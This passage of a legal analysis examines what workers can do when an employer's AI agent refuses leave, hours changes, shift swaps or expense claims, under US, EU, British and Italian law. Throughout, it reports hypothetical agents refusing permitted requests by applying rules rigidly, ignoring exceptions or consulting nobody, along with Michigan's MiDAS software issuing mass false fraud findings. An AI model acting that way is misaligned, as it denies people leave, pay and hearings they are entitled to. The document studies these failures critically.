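Suppose the agent refuses the technician's leave on 4 January 2027, the employer takes all the time it is allowed, and the technician replies on the day he receives each document he needs.

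| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 January | The agent refuses the leave |
| 3 February | Last day for the notice; he asks for more information and a human review |
| 13 February | Last day to confirm the request for review |
| 18 February | Last day to send the additional information |
| 20 March | Last day to complete the review |

That is 75 days from the refusal to the result, longer than the six weeks he wanted off. A courier under the EU's platform work directive should get a reply within two weeks of asking. Colorado's deadlines suit a rejected job applicant better than someone with a date for surgery. An employer may act sooner, and a technician who already knows about the refusal should ask for a person to review it without waiting for the formal notice.

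### Who can enforce Colorado's law

A worker can't sue under this law; only the attorney general can enforce its rules on notices, correction and review. The worker keeps any claim she has under other laws, including those against discrimination, and an employer can't defeat such a claim by showing that it complied with this law.

If the attorney general thinks a violation can be fixed, he must normally notify the employer and wait 60 days before suing. He can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. The wait gives an employer time to rewrite a notice, but it doesn't help a worker who needed leave months earlier. Employers may see little enforcement at first, because the attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw complained that this promise doesn't bind the office and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around.

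A lawsuit has delayed enforcement in Colorado. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the state's original AI law, and the US Justice Department joined on its side. The attorney general agreed to hold off, and on 27 April the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) made the pause binding. He may not start enforcement or investigations over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session, including the new one.

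xAI has 28 days after the "final adoption" of the rules to request the injunction. If the adoption on 19 November counts, the deadline is 17 December 2026. It could be later, since Staney describes the rules as adopted but not yet final.

The order restrains the attorney general, not employers, who still have to comply from January. But for now, nobody can enforce the law against an employer that ignores it. Even after winning the case, the attorney general might still be unable to act on earlier violations, because the order protects employers from enforcement over anything that happens before the ruling or in the two weeks after it. A worker whose employer refuses to review a decision in January may therefore never get a remedy under this law.

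### California's privacy regulations

California's regulations on automated decisions, which implement the state's main privacy law, also apply from 1 January 2027. They cover fewer employers than Colorado's law. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a business is covered only if it has annual revenue of about 28 million dollars or more, processes the personal information of at least 100,000 people or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

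The regulations apply only when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without "human involvement". To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

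A manager who clicks "confirm" without opening the file fails the second part of the test, so his refusals count as automated. If he reads the file, understands the recommendation and can reject it, he passes the test and California's regulations don't apply. In Colorado, his refusal could still give the worker rights, because the rules presume that the recommendation influenced him until the employer proves otherwise.

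For work, the significant decisions are hiring, promotion, demotion, suspension, termination, the allocation of work, and pay or other benefits. The regulations sort decisions by type and have no general test of how serious the effect is. This could help the warehouse worker, because deciding who works on Saturday is arguably an allocation of work, even if it affects only one shift.

Before using the software on a worker's data, the employer must tell her what it is for, how it works and what her rights are. She can later ask how the software processed her information, what output it produced and how the employer used that output. The employer must also either let her opt out, so that another process decides her request from the start, or let her appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the result.

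The employer chooses whether to offer an opt-out or an appeal. A worker has to opt out before she knows whether the agent will refuse her request, and she may hesitate if the human route is slower. With an appeal, she has to act only if the agent refuses. For the employer, an opt-out requires a second process for anyone who prefers a person, whereas only workers who have been refused will use an appeal. Many employers will probably choose the appeal, which also seems more useful to a worker with an ordinary request.

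Employers don't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal for many of the decisions an agent is likely to make. Decisions about allocating work or setting pay and benefits are exempt if the employer uses the software only for that purpose, the software works as intended and it doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A similar exemption covers software that only assesses whether applicants can do a job.

The warehouse worker may therefore be able to find out how the agent handled her swap, but not make anyone reconsider it. Finding out could still help her, since she might learn that the agent refused because of her colleague's certificate. The clerk is in a similar position if her hours count as an allocation of work, though an employer could argue that she asked to change when she works, not what she does. The salesman would have to argue that repayment for a dinner is compensation or a benefit, which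 is doubtful.

The technician's position is weak in California. Paid leave is probably a benefit, but unpaid leave and seated work fit the state's list less well, and if they do fit, the same exception may deny him an appeal. He would have a better argument if the agent also decided suspensions or promotions, because the employer would then not be using it only for work allocation and benefits. The seriousness of his case helps him under the GDPR and in Colorado, but it matters little under California's list until the employer suspends or dismisses him.

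### SB 947 and the discipline that follows a refusal

From 1 July 2027, California's SB 947 (signed on 30 September 2026) bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must corroborate its output with other information and give the employee a written notice afterwards. The employee can also ask for a description of the data about them that the system primarily used, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

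Sole, primary and lesser reliance may be hard to tell apart. If a manager reads only the system's recommendation and signs the dismissal, the employer has arguably relied on the system alone, regardless of what is written on the form. If the manager gives equal weight to the recommendation and a supervisor's report, the employer can argue that it didn't rely primarily on software and owes no notice under this law. The employee will rarely know how the manager reached the decision.

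The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. Earlier versions covered "workers" and the deactivation of their accounts, which would have mattered to people who work through apps. They also let workers sue and get a copy of the last 12 months of data used. The final law refers to employees, drops deactivation and requires only a description of the data. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. A union and an employer can explicitly waive the law in a collective agreement.

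SB 947 is also narrower than SB 7, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025. SB 7 would have required employers to notify workers of software used in a broad range of employment decisions, including those on hours, schedules and benefits, so the clerk would have known that software had a role in decisions about her hours. Newsom objected that the bill imposed notice requirements even on businesses that used innocuous tools. SB 947 avoids much of that objection by focusing on discipline and dismissal, so it doesn't cover a refused request.

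Suppose the technician has his operation despite the refusal. The attendance system records his missed shifts as unexcused absences and recommends dismissing him, and his employer dismisses him mainly on that basis. SB 947 applies to the dismissal, so the employer must corroborate the recommendation and send him a notice, and he can ask what data the system used. The law didn't apply when the agent refused his leave, because refusing leave is not discipline.

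This might not save the technician's job. His attendance record is accurate, and a reviewer who compares it with the door entry log will find that he was absent. The mistake happened weeks earlier, when the agent ignored an exception for late forms. A reviewer corroborating the record will find that mistake only by asking why he was away and whether the company should have approved his leave.

The same applies to the warehouse worker if she stays home on Saturday, and to the clerk if she starts leaving at 15:00 without permission. The salesman would come under SB 947 only if the company disciplined him for overspending. None of them gains anything from the law by accepting the refusal, but ignoring the refusal to get a notice and a second look would do them far more harm than good.

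### Other states and federal pre-emption

Most other American AI employment laws deal with hiring, discrimination or layoffs. The laws in New York City and Connecticut, for example, would not help any of the four employees. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring and promotion tools. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut employers giving official notice of large layoffs have had to disclose whether AI was involved, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*.

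Illinois comes closer, because since January 2026 its employers have had to tell employees when they use AI for certain decisions, including those on discipline and the terms and conditions of employment. The clerk and the technician could argue that hours and leave are among those terms. But they would be entitled only to notice that the employer uses AI, not to an explanation of why the agent refused their requests or to a human reviewer. In most of the country, a worker therefore has to rely on general employment law, such as the federal rules on medical leave and disability, which apply whether a person or an agent refused the request.

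In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Colorado case was the department's first attempt to invalidate one under that order, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, so the executive order alone doesn't override any.

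The case may also change before the court decides it. xAI sued over a law that Colorado has since replaced with a narrower one, and the court's order allows xAI to file an amended complaint. A ruling against Colorado wouldn't directly invalidate California's rules, but it would give employers and the Justice Department arguments to try in California. Until a court or Congress intervenes, California employers should prepare for the regulations in January and SB 947 in July.

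## Which employment laws already govern a refusal, whoever decides?

Under most employment law, the same rules apply whether a person or a machine refused a request. The outcome depends on whether the worker qualified, whether the employer had a permitted reason to refuse and whether the employer followed the required steps. A worker can therefore often win without finding out how the agent works.

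The clerk's main rights concern flexible working and come from Article 9 of the European Union's Work-Life Balance Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1158* (2019), and in Britain from *Part 8A Flexible working* of the Employment Rights Act 1996. The technician may be able to use the US Family and Medical Leave Act (FMLA) and the duties to accommodate disabled workers under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) and Britain's Equality Act. If he claims disability pay from an American employer's benefit plan, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) also gives him a right to appeal.

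| Law | Who can use it | Grounds for refusal | Reasons and deadline | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU flexible working | Parents of children up to at least age eight, and carers | No fixed list | Reasons for any refusal, within a reasonable period | Penalties set by each country |
| British flexible working | Every employee, from the first day | Eight business grounds | One of the eight grounds, within two months | Reconsideration and up to eight weeks' pay |
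| FMLA | Staff with a year's service and 1,250 hours in the past year, if the employer has 50 staff within 75 miles | Not eligible, no qualifying reason, leave used up, or paperwork missing | Eligibility within five business days, with a reason if the answer is no; decision within five business days of having enough information | Reinstatement and lost pay, often doubled |
| ADA | Disabled people who can do the job's essential tasks, at employers with 15 or more staff | Mainly undue hardship | No fixed deadline or general duty to give written reasons | Reinstatement, back pay and capped damages |
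| British reasonable adjustments | Disabled workers, if the employer knows or should know of the disability | The adjustment isn't reasonable | No fixed deadline or duty to give written reasons | Uncapped compensation |
| ERISA, disability benefits | Members of an employer's benefit plan | The plan's terms | Specific reasons, within 45 days unless extended | Internal appeal, then a lawsuit for the benefit |

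### The clerk's request in the EU

The clerk counts as a carer if her parent needs significant care or support for a serious medical reason. Her country may also require up to six months' service. If she qualifies, she has a right to ask for different hours, but the directive's preamble leaves the employer free to accept or refuse.

However, the employer must take into account both its own needs and the worker's. The clerk's agent checked how many people were on duty until five o'clock but didn't ask about her parent, so it arguably considered only the employer's needs. An agent that asked which afternoons mattered most, and whether three days a week would help, could probably take better account of both. Article 9 doesn't require a person to consider the request or the employer to give written reasons, although the directive does require written reasons when an employer refuses a flexible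 pattern of parental leave.

The directive is stronger on retaliation. An employer may not dismiss the clerk for asking, and if she suspects it did, she can demand substantiated reasons. But the rule that puts the burden of proof on the employer covers only people who applied for or took leave, not those who asked for flexible hours.

Article 6 also gives every worker five days of carers' leave a year. Countries can set conditions, but the directive itself doesn't let an employer refuse this leave because the team is short-staffed. An agent that applied the same staffing rule to both kinds of request could therefore refuse leave the employer must give.

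### Can a chatbot consult an employee?

British data protection law now generally lets an employer have an AI agent decide a request like the clerk's. Flexible working law limits this, because an employer must consult the employee before refusing a statutory request. The agent consulted nobody before refusing the clerk's request, so the refusal was unlawful even if the roster justified it.

Suppose instead that the agent first tells her about the staffing problem and asks whether there is anything else to consider. She replies in the chat that a colleague will cover for her. The statute doesn't define consultation, and no tribunal seems to have decided whether an exchange like this counts.

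The best guide is the code of practice by Acas (2024), the public body that advises on workplace disputes. Under the code, the employer should hold a private meeting in person or by video, or by phone if neither is possible, and the person holding it should have enough authority to decide. A text chat with an AI agent doesn't fit that description.

Ignoring the code isn't unlawful in itself, but tribunals take it into account. An employer could argue that a meeting is meant to gather the relevant facts before a decision, and that a good text chat with the agent does this just as well. That argument fails if the agent can't approve an exception or an alternative, because nothing the worker typed could have changed the outcome.

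The Employment Rights Act 2025 will make relying on the chat much riskier for employers. Its changes to flexible working should take effect in autumn 2027, probably in October, according to Make UK, a manufacturers' association. Employers will then have to hold a meeting before refusing a request, to try to reach agreement, and discuss alternatives if the original request isn't feasible. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* explains that they won't be able to handle a refusal only in writing.

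The government originally proposed that a decision-maker attend the meeting, but dropped the idea in its September 2026 response. An employer might therefore still let a voice agent hold the meeting, or send a junior colleague to listen to the clerk and have the agent decide from the notes. Either would fit badly with the aim of reaching agreement, which requires someone who is able to agree. The government has yet to publish the detailed regulations, which could still require a human.

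The 2025 Act also changes what a tribunal can examine. According to the Department for Business and Trade's consultation paper *Make Work Pay* (2026), an employer must currently name one of the eight business grounds but needn't explain its thinking, and employees can challenge only the procedure. From 2027 the employer must explain why its refusal is reasonable, and a tribunal can disagree. The clerk's employer could cite an "inability to re-organise work among existing staff", but it would struggle to defend the refusal as reasonable once the tribunal heard that a colleague had already offered to cover.

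Even a clerk who wins may not get the hours she requested. The tribunal can order the employer to reconsider and can award her up to eight weeks' pay, at most £6,008 since April 2026, according to Bowery in *ERA reforms in depth*. He adds that employees often bring a discrimination claim as well, because compensation for discrimination is uncapped.

The two-month deadline is also generous to the employer. The clerk asked on 30 November to change her hours from 11 January, so a lawful answer could arrive more than two weeks after she needed to start. The two months include any appeal, which Acas recommends but the law doesn't require, now or from 2027. An agent could help her here, since it can approve an easy request in seconds.

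Her request counts as statutory only if it is in writing and says that it is a statutory request. It must also give its date, the change she wants, when it should start and any earlier requests. A chat tool that asks only for her preferred hours could leave her with an informal request and none of these rights. Acas expects employers to tell staff what to include, and an agent could easily ask for it.

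### What a late form can cost the technician

The FMLA gives American workers a firmer right. An eligible worker can take up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave a year for a serious health condition, and an employer cannot refuse it because of short staffing. Six weeks for back surgery should easily qualify.

The technician's employer may ask for a medical certificate. It must normally give him at least 15 days to provide one, and longer if he can't meet that deadline despite diligent, good-faith efforts. Suppose his certificate was due on the 3rd and arrived on the 10th, and he has no excuse. The federal regulations let the employer deny him the FMLA's protection until the certificate arrives, but not afterwards. If his operation is on the 20th, he loses no protected leave. If an agent refuses all six weeks because the certificate was late, the refusal breaks the law, even if the company's policy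 contains no exception for late certificates.

An employer that wrongly refuses the leave has "interfered" with the worker's rights. The worker generally doesn't have to prove a bad motive, but he does have to show harm. In *Ragsdale v. Wolverine World Wide* (2002), the Supreme Court rejected a rule that automatically gave workers more leave when an employer failed to send the right notice. A worker therefore has a weak claim if a late notice made no difference to him.

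If the technician has his operation anyway and the company dismisses him for missing shifts, the FMLA covers him, because an employer may not count protected leave against him under its attendance policy. A reviewer under California's SB 947 could easily miss the company's mistake. The technician can complain to the Department of Labor or sue, normally within two years, or three if the violation was wilful.

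Much of the FMLA procedure is counting hours and sending standard notices, which an agent could lawfully do alone. But the regulations require the employer to use a health care provider, a personnel professional, a leave administrator or a manager to check a certificate with the surgeon, so an agent shouldn't do it. Under the regulations, the employer and employee should also resolve disputes about whether leave qualifies "through discussions", which the employer must document. A chat with an agent that can only repeat its refusal isn't a discussion, even if the employer calls it one.

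The Department of Labor warned in an April 2024 bulletin that employers could violate the FMLA by using automated systems without responsible human oversight to determine eligibility, calculate leave or judge the reason for it. The bulletin dates from the Biden administration, whose AI policy President Trump reversed, so it is a weak guide to how the department will act now. But whatever the administration's AI policy, an employer is liable for wrongly refusing leave, whether a person or software made the decision.

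The FMLA could also help the clerk if she worked in the United States and her parent had a serious health condition. She could take the last two hours of each day as unpaid leave if the care required it. But the Act wouldn't entitle her to start two hours earlier to make up the pay, and no general federal law gives private-sector employees a right to request flexible hours.

### Accommodation and the interactive process

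After his surgery, the technician needs work he can do sitting down. If his back problem counts as a disability, the ADA requires his employer to provide a reasonable accommodation unless that would cause undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense. The employer can choose a different accommodation from the one he asked for, as long as it works.

The ADA's regulations describe an "informal, interactive process" for finding a reasonable accommodation. The employer and the worker identify what the worker can't do and which changes would let him do his job. For example, a technician may ask for a seated job when a high stool at his own bench would be enough. An agent that only accepts or rejects the request as worded would never find that option.

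The regulations don't require a face-to-face meeting, and employers already conduct much of the process by form and email. An agent that asked sensible questions and immediately approved the stool would be hard to fault. Refusing is riskier because undue hardship depends on the accommodation's actual cost and the employer's resources, so the agent would need that information and the authority to offer alternatives. No court seems to have decided whether a conversation with a chatbot alone can satisfy the duty.

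The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ADA, published guidance on AI and disability in 2022. The guidance mainly concerned software that assesses applicants and employees, so it didn't resolve this question either. The agency removed it from its website in January 2025.

In most federal courts, a worker can't win by showing that the interactive process was poor unless they also show that a reasonable accommodation existed. The Amazon employees who complained of automated refusals would face the same requirement under the ADA, so proving that software made the decisions wouldn't be enough. California's disability law treats a failure to engage in the interactive process in good faith as a separate violation, so a court there is more likely to have to decide whether a chatbot can take part in that process.

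Skipping the conversation can also be expensive under federal law. An employer that failed to accommodate a disabled person can avoid compensatory and punitive damages by proving that it made good-faith efforts to find a solution "in consultation with" that person. It cannot prove this if its agent simply sent a refusal.

Under Britain's Equality Act, the test is whether the employer made reasonable adjustments. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held in *Tarbuck v Sainsbury's Supermarkets* (2006) that employers have no separate duty to consult about them. An agent could therefore lawfully handle the technician's request without a human if it got the answer right, though it is less likely to do so if it asks no questions. A disability under the Act must normally have lasted, or be likely to last, at least a year, so a long-standing back condition would qualify more easily than a short recovery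 from surgery.

An employer can defend itself by showing that it didn't know about the disability and couldn't reasonably have been expected to know. That defence would be weak if the technician had described his back problem to the company's agent, even if no person read the chat.

The agent could also apply the wrong test. If the technician asks for shorter days because of his back, the agent may treat this as a flexible working request and check it against the eight business grounds. Acas says the duty to make adjustments is separate, so a ground that would justify refusing the clerk may not justify refusing him. The government considered requiring employers to ask whether a flexible working request is also a request for an adjustment, but Bowery reports that it will leave this to guidance. Employers can still program their agents to ask.

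### The strongest appeal covers benefits

The technician may also want to be paid while he recovers. If his American employer provides disability pay through an insurer or a benefit plan, the claim probably falls under ERISA. If the company keeps paying his salary from its own funds, it usually doesn't. Leave and pay are separate decisions, and he has different rights against each, which an agent would hide by answering both with "not approved".

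Section 503 of ERISA requires a plan to give specific reasons for refusing a claim and to offer a "full and fair review". A federal regulation, 29 CFR 2560.503-1, sets out the details. The plan has 45 days to decide a disability claim and can extend this twice, by 30 days each time, for reasons beyond its control. If it refuses the claim, it must cite the plan provisions behind the refusal and tell the worker what further information they could supply and why it is needed. If the plan disagreed with the worker's doctor, it must explain why.

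The plan must also include in its refusal any internal rules, guidelines or "similar criteria" it relied on, or state that there were none. These could include an AI agent's instructions for applying the plan. An employee whose expense claim is refused because of hidden notes in Ramp's software has no comparable right to see them.

The technician then has 180 days to appeal, and can get free copies of all the relevant documents. He can add new evidence, such as his hospital discharge letter. The reviewer must not defer to the first decision, and cannot be the person who made it or that person's subordinate. The plan has 45 days to decide the appeal, or 90 in special circumstances. If the plan fails to follow the procedure, he can normally go straight to court, where the judge may decide the claim without deferring to the plan. If the plan does follow it, courts often defer, because many plans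 give their administrators discretion.

The regulation doesn't expressly require a person to make the first decision, so an agent might lawfully refuse the claim. But the appeal has to go to a fiduciary named in the plan, meaning a person or organisation legally bound to act in the members' interests. If the refusal involved a medical judgment, that fiduciary must consult a qualified health professional who played no part in the first decision. A second copy of the same model can't take either role, even if the employer argues that an agent's refusal leaves no "individual" for the reviewer to differ from. The fiduciary could presumably use the model to organise the file, though. Unlike Colorado's law on automated decisions, ERISA also lets the technician sue for the benefit itself.

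The closest ruling so far, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, concerns health insurance. Patients alleged that the insurer used a program to pick out claims to refuse, and that its doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the files. The patients' plans said that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case continue, reasoning that a doctor's perfunctory approval of an algorithm's work would not match that wording.

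The judge was assessing the patients' unproven allegations. The reasoning also depended on what these plans promised, so it may not help members of a plan that doesn't say who decides. Still, it gives employees an argument that doesn't depend on data protection law. If a company's handbook promises that a manager will consider each request, a manager who only clicks "confirm" may be breaking that promise, provided that the handbook is legally binding.

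### What is left for the swap and the expense claim

None of these regimes normally covers the warehouse worker's shift swap. She keeps the same hours and pay, and has no general right to choose which Saturdays she works. British employees can use the flexible working procedure to ask for different working times, but it is for changes to the terms of employment, so it suits a permanent move to Sundays better than a single swap. Her rights therefore depend mainly on her contract, any union agreement and the company's swap policy. If the policy promises a swap whenever a qualified colleague agrees, she can ask the employer to honour it and correct the certificate record. If it only says that the company may allow swaps, her case is much weaker.

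This could change if she wants Saturday off because it is her Sabbath. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), brought by a postal worker who wouldn't work on Sundays, the US Supreme Court held that an employer must accommodate religious practice unless the burden would be substantial in the overall context of its business. An expired forklift certificate would still be a good reason to reject this colleague, but the employer might then have to help her find a different colleague. An agent that never asks why she wants the day off would have no basis for identifying that possible duty.

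The salesman's claim depends on whether the company owes him the 60 euros. His contract or the expense policy may settle that, but some wage laws give workers further rights. California requires employers to repay employees' necessary work expenses, and a company can't avoid this through its own policy. If the client dinner was a necessary part of his work, a meal limit might not settle the claim. Federal wage law generally helps only if work expenses push his pay below the legal minimum.

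In Britain, the law against unlawful deductions from wages doesn't cover expenses, so he would have to sue for breach of contract. While he still works for the company, he would have to do that in the ordinary civil courts, not an employment tribunal. Few people would sue their employer over a dinner, so his best chance of getting the money is probably to ask someone in the finance department to read the linked file with the higher limit for client meals.

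## What do public employers owe their staff?

A city, a ministry or a state school has most of the duties that employment law places on a private company. As part of the state, it must also follow public law, which limits how officials use the state's power, including over their own staff.

Officials usually have to give reasons for a decision against someone, and they have to hear a person before taking away something that person is entitled to. Officials who are given discretion by law have to use it themselves or delegate it to someone the law allows. They also can't follow a policy so rigidly that no exception is possible. An AI agent that refuses every late medical form without asking why it was late could break that rule, even if the policy on late forms is lawful.

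How much of this applies to staff depends on the country. English courts treat most disputes between public bodies and their employees as ordinary contract cases. In Germany, public law governs civil servants, while many other public employees have contracts much like private-sector ones. In the United States, the Constitution binds every public employer but protects only some of the things an employee might ask for.

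### Which requests the US Constitution protects

Suppose the four employees work for an American city, and the salesman sells advertising space on its buses. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids the city to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, which in practice means notice and a fair chance to respond. A job or a benefit can count as property, but only if a statute, a city charter, a contract or a similar source entitles the person to it. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that wanting or expecting something isn't enough.

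The warehouse worker's swap therefore has no constitutional protection if her supervisor may allow or refuse swaps as he likes. The same goes for the clerk's new hours, unless a city rule or a union agreement promises them to anyone who meets certain conditions. The salesman may well be entitled to his money, but the Supreme Court held in *Lujan v. G & G Fire Sprinklers* (2001) that when a state withholds a payment due under a contract, an ordinary lawsuit for breach of contract can be all the process the Constitution requires.

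Employees have the most protection when they could lose the job itself. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), a school board dismissed a security guard for concealing a felony conviction on his application form. He said he had thought it was a misdemeanour, but the board hadn't asked him for an explanation before dismissing him. Ohio law let the board dismiss him only for cause, so the Supreme Court treated the job as his property. Before dismissing such an employee, a public employer must tell him the charges, explain its evidence and let him give his side.

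Courts still enforce this rule. Cincinnati's city manager dismissed the fire chief in 2023 without a hearing, although the city charter protected the chief from dismissal without cause. The chief had signed a memorandum stating that the city could dismiss people in posts like his at any time. In *Washington v. City of Cincinnati* (2026), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit said that only "clear and unmistakable" language can waive the right to due process, and it let his claim against the manager continue. A similar sentence in the terms of use of a city's personnel AI agent would probably not waive that right either.

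The *Loudermill* rule could save the technician's job. If the city wants to dismiss him for missing shifts during his operation, he can first explain that the agent wrongly refused his leave. The rule applies only if his job is protected against dismissal without cause, and employees on probation often lack that protection.

He may also be owed a hearing over the leave itself, if the city's rules entitle him to that leave. Sick leave he has already earned is more likely to qualify than leave his manager may grant as a favour. A court would then decide how much procedure he is due by weighing three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976): what he stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to go wrong and how much another safeguard would help, and the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard. He could lose his operation or his income, the agent never asks why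 a form is late, and reading a hospital letter takes a few minutes, so he has a good argument that someone should hear from him before the refusal takes effect.

The three factors don't always favour the individual. George Eldridge wanted a hearing before the government stopped his disability benefits, but the Supreme Court held that a chance to respond in writing beforehand and a hearing afterwards were enough.

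### The scores that Houston's teachers couldn't check

A hearing is of little use to an employee who can't check the evidence. A federal judge in Texas addressed this problem in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017).

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated many of its teachers partly with software from SAS. The software compared the growth in test scores of each teacher's students with the state average, adjusted the result for statistical uncertainty and sorted teachers into five bands. In 2012 the district made a teacher's low score a reason not to renew their contract. It also set a target for at least 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective to leave, but only 20% to 25% of them left each year.

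Texas law allowed a teacher facing dismissal to bring a representative, cross-examine witnesses and present her own evidence. But SAS kept its program secret even from the district, which didn't check the scores. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce them, even with far more access than any teacher would get.

The district also told teachers that it wouldn't recalculate one teacher's score, because it would have to pay SAS to rerun the analysis for everyone, and other teachers' ratings might change. The judge concluded that a teacher couldn't verify her own score without the data behind everyone else's.

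He relied on a 1982 appeals court ruling about two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed over a drug test. The controllers could read about the laboratory's methods and question its director, but they couldn't have the samples retested because the samples no longer existed, so the court overturned the dismissals.

The district replied that its hearing officers could treat the score as just one factor. The judge found it hard to believe that any of them would freely ignore the number that the district used to define an ineffective teacher. A court could be just as skeptical of an employer that describes its agent's recommendation as one factor among several but sets targets that push managers to follow it.

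The district had a better argument about trade secrets. The judge agreed that the Constitution doesn't force SAS to publish its program, but held that the district then couldn't base dismissals on the secret program. The right remedy, in the judge's view, was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". In the EU, by contrast, an authority or a court can decide how much of the trade secret the worker gets to see.

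The teachers lost their other claims. The judge held that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools", so the scores could be lawful even if they measured teaching crudely. The ruling protects jobs but not everything else the scores affected, and the judge cited a Tennessee decision that teachers have no protected interest in bonuses. He only refused to dismiss the main claim before trial, so he made no final finding against the district, and other courts don't have to follow him.

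The district settled the case in October 2017, before it went to trial. It agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as teachers can't independently test or challenge the scores, according to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union. It also agreed to set up a panel that includes teachers to discuss how it evaluates them, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs.

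What a public employer owes a worker after an AI agent's decision depends largely on what the agent was doing. If it refused the technician leave because his form arrived on the 10th instead of the 3rd, he can check both dates and the rule without seeing the model. If the city dismisses him because an agent gave him a low reliability score, he is in much the same position as the Houston teachers.

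### Italy's teacher transfers

Italy's education ministry used software to decide where teachers would work. The software assigned one group, hired in a national recruitment drive in 2015, to provinces far from home, and they couldn't find out why. Teachers hired in a later phase got better placements. On 8 April 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for the first group in judgment 2270/2019.

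The court approved of automation for large sorting tasks with fixed rules, which software does faster and without favouritism. But as Desantis (2019) explains in *L'algoritmo nelle procedure valutative della P.A*, it regarded the rule inside the software as itself an administrative act. People must therefore be able to know the rule, in words as well as formulas, and judges must be able to review it. The ministry couldn't show how the software had assigned the posts, and the court held that this alone made the procedure defective, so the teachers didn't have to prove that a correct program would have sent them elsewhere.

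A second dispute concerned teachers whom the ministry transferred in 2016 to areas they hadn't requested, or had listed only as a last resort. In T.A.R. Lazio's *sentenza del 27.5.2019, n. 6606* (2019), a lower court thought software could assist an official but never replace the official's judgment. In its *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019), however, the Council of State saw no reason in principle to keep algorithms out of discretionary decisions, but it set three conditions, which AteneoWeb's *Algoritmi in ambito amministrativo il Consiglio di Stato delinea i limiti* summarises.

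- **Knowability.** People have a right to know that an automated process concerns them and to get meaningful information about its logic. The court added that a company supplying software to the state can't rely on confidentiality to prevent this.
- **Non-exclusivity.** A decision with legal or similarly significant effects can't rest on software alone. A person must be able to check the result and confirm or reject it.
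- **Non-discrimination.** The public body must use suitable mathematical or statistical methods, correct inaccurate data and prevent discriminatory effects.

These conditions largely come from the GDPR, including Article 22. The court treated them as principles of administrative law, which gave public employees a way to have a decision annulled. Annulment is often more useful than a fine against the employer. Italy's 2025 AI law allows public bodies to use AI only to support their decisions, and a person remains responsible for those decisions.

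Teachers whom the software transferred in 2016 had to wait until the end of 2019 for the court's final ruling. By then, many had presumably moved house, commuted for years or given up.

### What happened when Michigan automated fraud findings

The MiDAS system at Michigan's unemployment agency is one of the best-documented examples of a public body letting software decide individual cases in large numbers. Although the agency wasn't deciding requests from its own staff, many of the system's errors could happen in a personnel office.

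MiDAS went live in October 2013. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, it spread a person's quarterly income evenly over the weeks, even if the person had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them. Someone who lost a job mid-quarter could appear to have hidden earnings. The software then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, with ten days to reply. Certain answers, or a failure to reply, produced an automatic finding of fraud. The state could then demand the benefits back with heavy penalties, and take the money from wages or tax refunds.

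The best-known error rate, 93%, comes from an early review in which the agency rechecked 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The agency later reviewed all 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and hadn't appealed. By the State of Michigan's count, the software alone had decided 40,195 of these, and reviewers reversed 85% of those decisions. A reversal meant only that the person hadn't committed fraud, so some of these people may still have received too much money by mistake.

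In the other 22,589 cases, the software had referred suspected fraud to staff. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that the agency reversed about 44,000 findings overall, so roughly 44% of the findings that involved staff must have been wrong as well. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) suggests a reason. Among the cases involving staff that had been reversed by then, the agency had used averaged wages in 72%. Averaging can give investigators the wrong weekly income, which will often lead even careful ones to the wrong conclusion.

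The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Its victims then spent years in two sets of courts.

In the federal case, *Cahoo*, the Sixth Circuit held in 2019 that people had a clearly established right to a hearing before the state cut off their benefits or seized their tax refunds, even when a computer did so. The plaintiffs alleged that MiDAS sent its questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer used, and that most learned of the finding only after the deadline to appeal, according to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019).

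By 2023 the case had shrunk to four plaintiffs and two supervisors, and the same court ruled for the supervisors. The evidence showed that these four had received notices and could have appealed before the state took anything from them. Officials are personally liable only for violating clearly established rights, and no earlier ruling had found notices like these inadequate. The court therefore never decided whether the notices were good enough (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). A public employer whose agent sends a vague refusal with a link to an appeal form could benefit from the lack of a ruling on that question.

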